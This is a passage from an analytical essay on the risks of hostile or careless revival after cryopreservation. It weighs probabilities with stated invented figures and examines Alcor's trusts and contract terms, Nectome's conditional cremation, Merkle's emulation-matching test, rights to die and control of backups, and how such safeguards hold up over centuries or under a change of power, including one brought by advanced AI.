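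One familiar reply is that an advanced society would also be kind. Story says nobody can know this, and credits Thau with more ingenious replies. The challenge seems to count much more against requiring preservation than against subsidizing it. People who dread a bad revival can decline a subsidized offer, but a government that requires preservation has to decide for everyone how much happiness makes up for torture. Mass preservation would also concentrate the risk, because a single hostile regime could seize the brains of an entire nation.

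### Would only kind people pay for revival?

*Cryonics companies should let people make conditions for reawakening*, a LessWrong post, reports that Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, another provider, told its writer that only a good world would go to the trouble of reviving anyone. The post says most people in the online cryonics debate gave the same answer.

How much revival tells someone about her revivers depends on how expensive it is. The figures in this table are invented.

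| Society that controls her brain | Share of futures | Chance it revives her if revival is expensive | Chance it revives her if revival is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Indifferent | 60% | 1% | 20% |
| Exploitative | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| **Chance that the society is kind, if she wakes up** | | **90%** | **57%** |

When revival is expensive, indifferent societies rarely bother with it, and exploitative ones can usually find cheaper minds. Being revived is then good evidence that the revivers are kind. That evidence weakens if revival becomes cheap, because someone might do it out of idle curiosity. So the argument is most convincing for the first people to be revived, since revival will probably still be expensive then.

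It also assumes that the reviver pays. Alcor invests part of each member's money, partly to build up funds for eventual revival. If that money pays for a member's revival, the revival is evidence that a contractor wanted the fee, but little evidence of how anyone will treat her afterwards.

Even goodwill might not be enough to protect revived people. The LessWrong writer feared a selfish world less than a well-meaning one that would restrict people's lives for their own good and refuse to let them die, as many countries do with terminally ill patients. Story makes a similar point about his virtual world, where a rule against suicide might protect most residents but trap a newcomer from the 21st century.

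### Does refusing help the wrong people?

Turchin's warning that refusing revival backfires assumes that hostile revivers can ignore the refusal. They can ignore a written refusal, but if the person is buried or cremated, no one will have her brain, and hostile revivers would have to reconstruct her from whatever traces she left.

Suppose a preserved woman has a 5% chance of a kind revival and a 0.05% chance of a hostile one. If she chooses cremation instead, she has a 0.5% chance of a kind reconstruction from her records and a 0.02% chance of a hostile one. Cremation raises the hostile share of her possible revivals from 1% to almost 4%, as Turchin would predict, but it cuts her chance of a hostile revival by more than half. The share would matter more than the chance only if she were certain to wake up somewhere, as some people believe would happen in a large enough multiverse.

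These figures also change the threshold for accepting preservation. Because she might return even without a preserved brain, preservation adds only 4.5 percentage points to the chance of the good outcome and 0.03 points to the chance of the bad one. It is therefore worthwhile unless the bad outcome is more than 150 times as bad as the good one is good.

The same reasoning applies to someone who wants to save diaries, recordings and DNA for a future reconstruction. Turchin recommends collecting such data in case better methods fail. But a person who fears reconstruction has much less power to prevent it than to prevent the revival of a preserved brain, because the brain is stored in one tank and personal data may already be on thousands of servers.

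### Guardians, money and instructions

Someone in storage can't defend her own interests, so the simplest safeguard is to put her in the care of people who expect to need the same protection. Alcor keeps the money for storage in two trusts, each with five unpaid trustees. All the trustees must have signed up for preservation, and normally three of the five must have a relative or partner already in storage. These rules give them a strong reason to maintain the tanks and to set a good precedent for revival.

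The trusts replaced an arrangement from the early days of cryonics in which relatives paid for storage in instalments. Some providers lost patients when the payments stopped. Alcor instead takes the full amount at death and tries to cover storage from investment income. Its main trust has been irrevocable since 1999, so the board can't cancel it to get through a bad year. The investment account held about $16.4 million at the end of 2022, 13% less than a year earlier.

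However, the law doesn't recognise the people in storage as persons, so they can't be the trusts' beneficiaries, and Alcor is the beneficiary instead. Alcor can sue the trustees if they misuse the money, but if Alcor mistreated someone in storage, she would have no standing to sue. A guardian with a legal right to sue on her behalf would help, especially one who worked for neither Alcor nor the trusts.

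Members can also record how they want to return in Alcor's detailed statement of revival preferences, but Alcor says it can't guarantee that anyone will follow it so far in the future. In its *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*, Alcor promises good-faith efforts to respect members' choices about preservation, but keeps "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to comply. It can also amend the agreement with 30 days' written notice, which a preserved member can't read. This flexibility may be sensible in a contract that could last for centuries, but it means members have no guaranteed right to die.

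A bolder instruction is to destroy the brain if the world becomes too dangerous. Nectome is prepared to accept such conditions and cremate the client when they are met. Suppose this would prevent 80% of bad revivals but also, by mistake, 10% of good ones. The chance of a good revival would fall from 5% to 4.5%, the chance of a bad one would fall from 0.05% to 0.01%, and the limit would rise from 100 to 450. That is a large improvement for someone who mainly fears a trap.

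### Reviving people without hurting them

Alcor's revival plans deal mostly with accidents. In *Revival of Alcor Patients*, Merkle (2018) thinks cryonicists will probably have to develop much of the repair technology themselves, since other companies may have no use for robots that work in frozen tissue. If so, the first revivers would probably be friendly to the people in storage.

Testing a revival method creates a problem, because a failed revival might produce a new person, in anguish, who never consented to the experiment. Merkle proposes a test that avoids waking anyone:

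1. Researchers place recording devices throughout the brain of a terminally ill volunteer, and use the recorded nerve impulses to build an emulation.
2. After the volunteer's legal death, they preserve the brain with the same imperfect methods that Alcor used on its existing patients.
3. They carry out the cold part of the repair, scan the result and build a second emulation from the scan.
4. They compare the two emulations as files, without running the second, and calculate how closely they match.

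The volunteer can ask the researchers to run the first emulation, but the test doesn't require it. Researchers would check that the tissue survives warming by thawing cubes a millimetre across, which are too small to feel anything.

This is a good safeguard against Story's brain-damage trap. It wouldn't ensure perfect revivals, because Merkle would eventually go ahead even if the match stayed well below 100%. He expects the result to be a healthy person with some amnesia. Members could reduce the risk by stating in advance the lowest match they would accept, but the test protects only people whose revivers choose to run it.

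Merkle also wants revivers to copy all the information that makes up a patient's personality before they try anything risky. A backup protects her if the repair goes wrong, but a thief could run any copy. Revivers could encrypt the scan and divide the key among several guardians, so that none of them could use it alone. But they can't encrypt the brain itself, and they would have to decrypt the scan to revive her.

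Ettinger told people who feared an unhappy future that they could kill themselves or go back into the freezer. Buben, too, thinks worries about adapting to the future hardly change the wager, especially if suicide remains possible. A right to end one's revived life would therefore be very valuable, because it would make most otherwise inescapable bad experiences short. A right to return to storage might be easier to obtain from a protective society, because it would let a miserable person leave without dying.

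For an emulation, either right requires control over copies. If a woman switches herself off, her host can restart her from last week's backup, so she would also need the power to delete every backup. Merkle's plan is designed to prevent anyone from doing that by accident. One compromise would be to delete the backups only after she has repeated the request over several months and an independent guardian has checked that nobody has pressured her.

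These rights depend on the law treating her as a person. Merkle notes that the law barely restricts what anyone may do with data that describes a human mind. Legal personhood would allow her to own property, refuse work and go to court.

### Centuries, or a change of power

Safeguards can fail slowly through neglect or suddenly when somebody new takes control.

| Safeguard | Over centuries of ordinary change | If a hostile power takes control |
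|---|---|---|
| Trustees with relatives in storage | Weakens as families forget, unless people stop ageing | Fails when the trustees lose the building |
| Irrevocable trust | Could last if courts and investments do | Fails, because the new power can seize the money |
| Written preferences | The document may survive, but later readers must interpret it | Fails |
| Divided key to a brain scan | Risky, because guardians may lose their parts | Holds until enough guardians give in |
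| Legal personhood and a right to die | Lasts as long as lawmakers support it | Fails |
| Instruction to destroy the brain | Works, but a false alarm is fatal | Works only if someone acts in time |

Medieval chantries give some idea of how long a trust for the dead can last. These were endowments that wealthy people in England left to pay priests to pray for their souls forever. Some operated for centuries. Then the official religion changed, and in 1547 the Crown abolished them and took the money. The people in power now thought the prayers were worthless, and the donors weren't alive to object.

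Cryonics trustees face a similar danger even without a hostile government. Merkle expects medicine to have made terminal illness rare by the time revival is possible. New members would then stop joining, and support for the people in storage would depend on their old friends and relatives. These friends and relatives might keep caring indefinitely if they had stopped ageing, but if they had died before the cures arrived, there might be hardly anyone left with a personal reason to revive the people in storage.

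AI could make the wait for revival much shorter, so the organisation storing a person would be more likely to last long enough. An organisation with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 79% chance of lasting from 2026 until 2050, but less than a 4% chance of lasting until 2350. Some supporters argue that preservation makes sense however AI turns out. They reason that if AI soon cures most diseases, preservation saves people who would otherwise die just before the cures arrive. If AI progress stalls, the ordinary medical case for preservation still applies. If AI kills everyone, a person who paid for storage has lost only the money.

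That argument leaves out futures in which AI lets someone keep people alive in misery, rather than helping or killing them. A shorter wait reduces the danger of neglect but not of a change of power, because the arrival of advanced AI might itself be the largest change of power in history. Someone who expects to be in storage when that happens should not rely much on contracts and trusts. An instruction to destroy her brain would protect her better, but her guardians would have to follow it before they knew whether the new rulers were kind.
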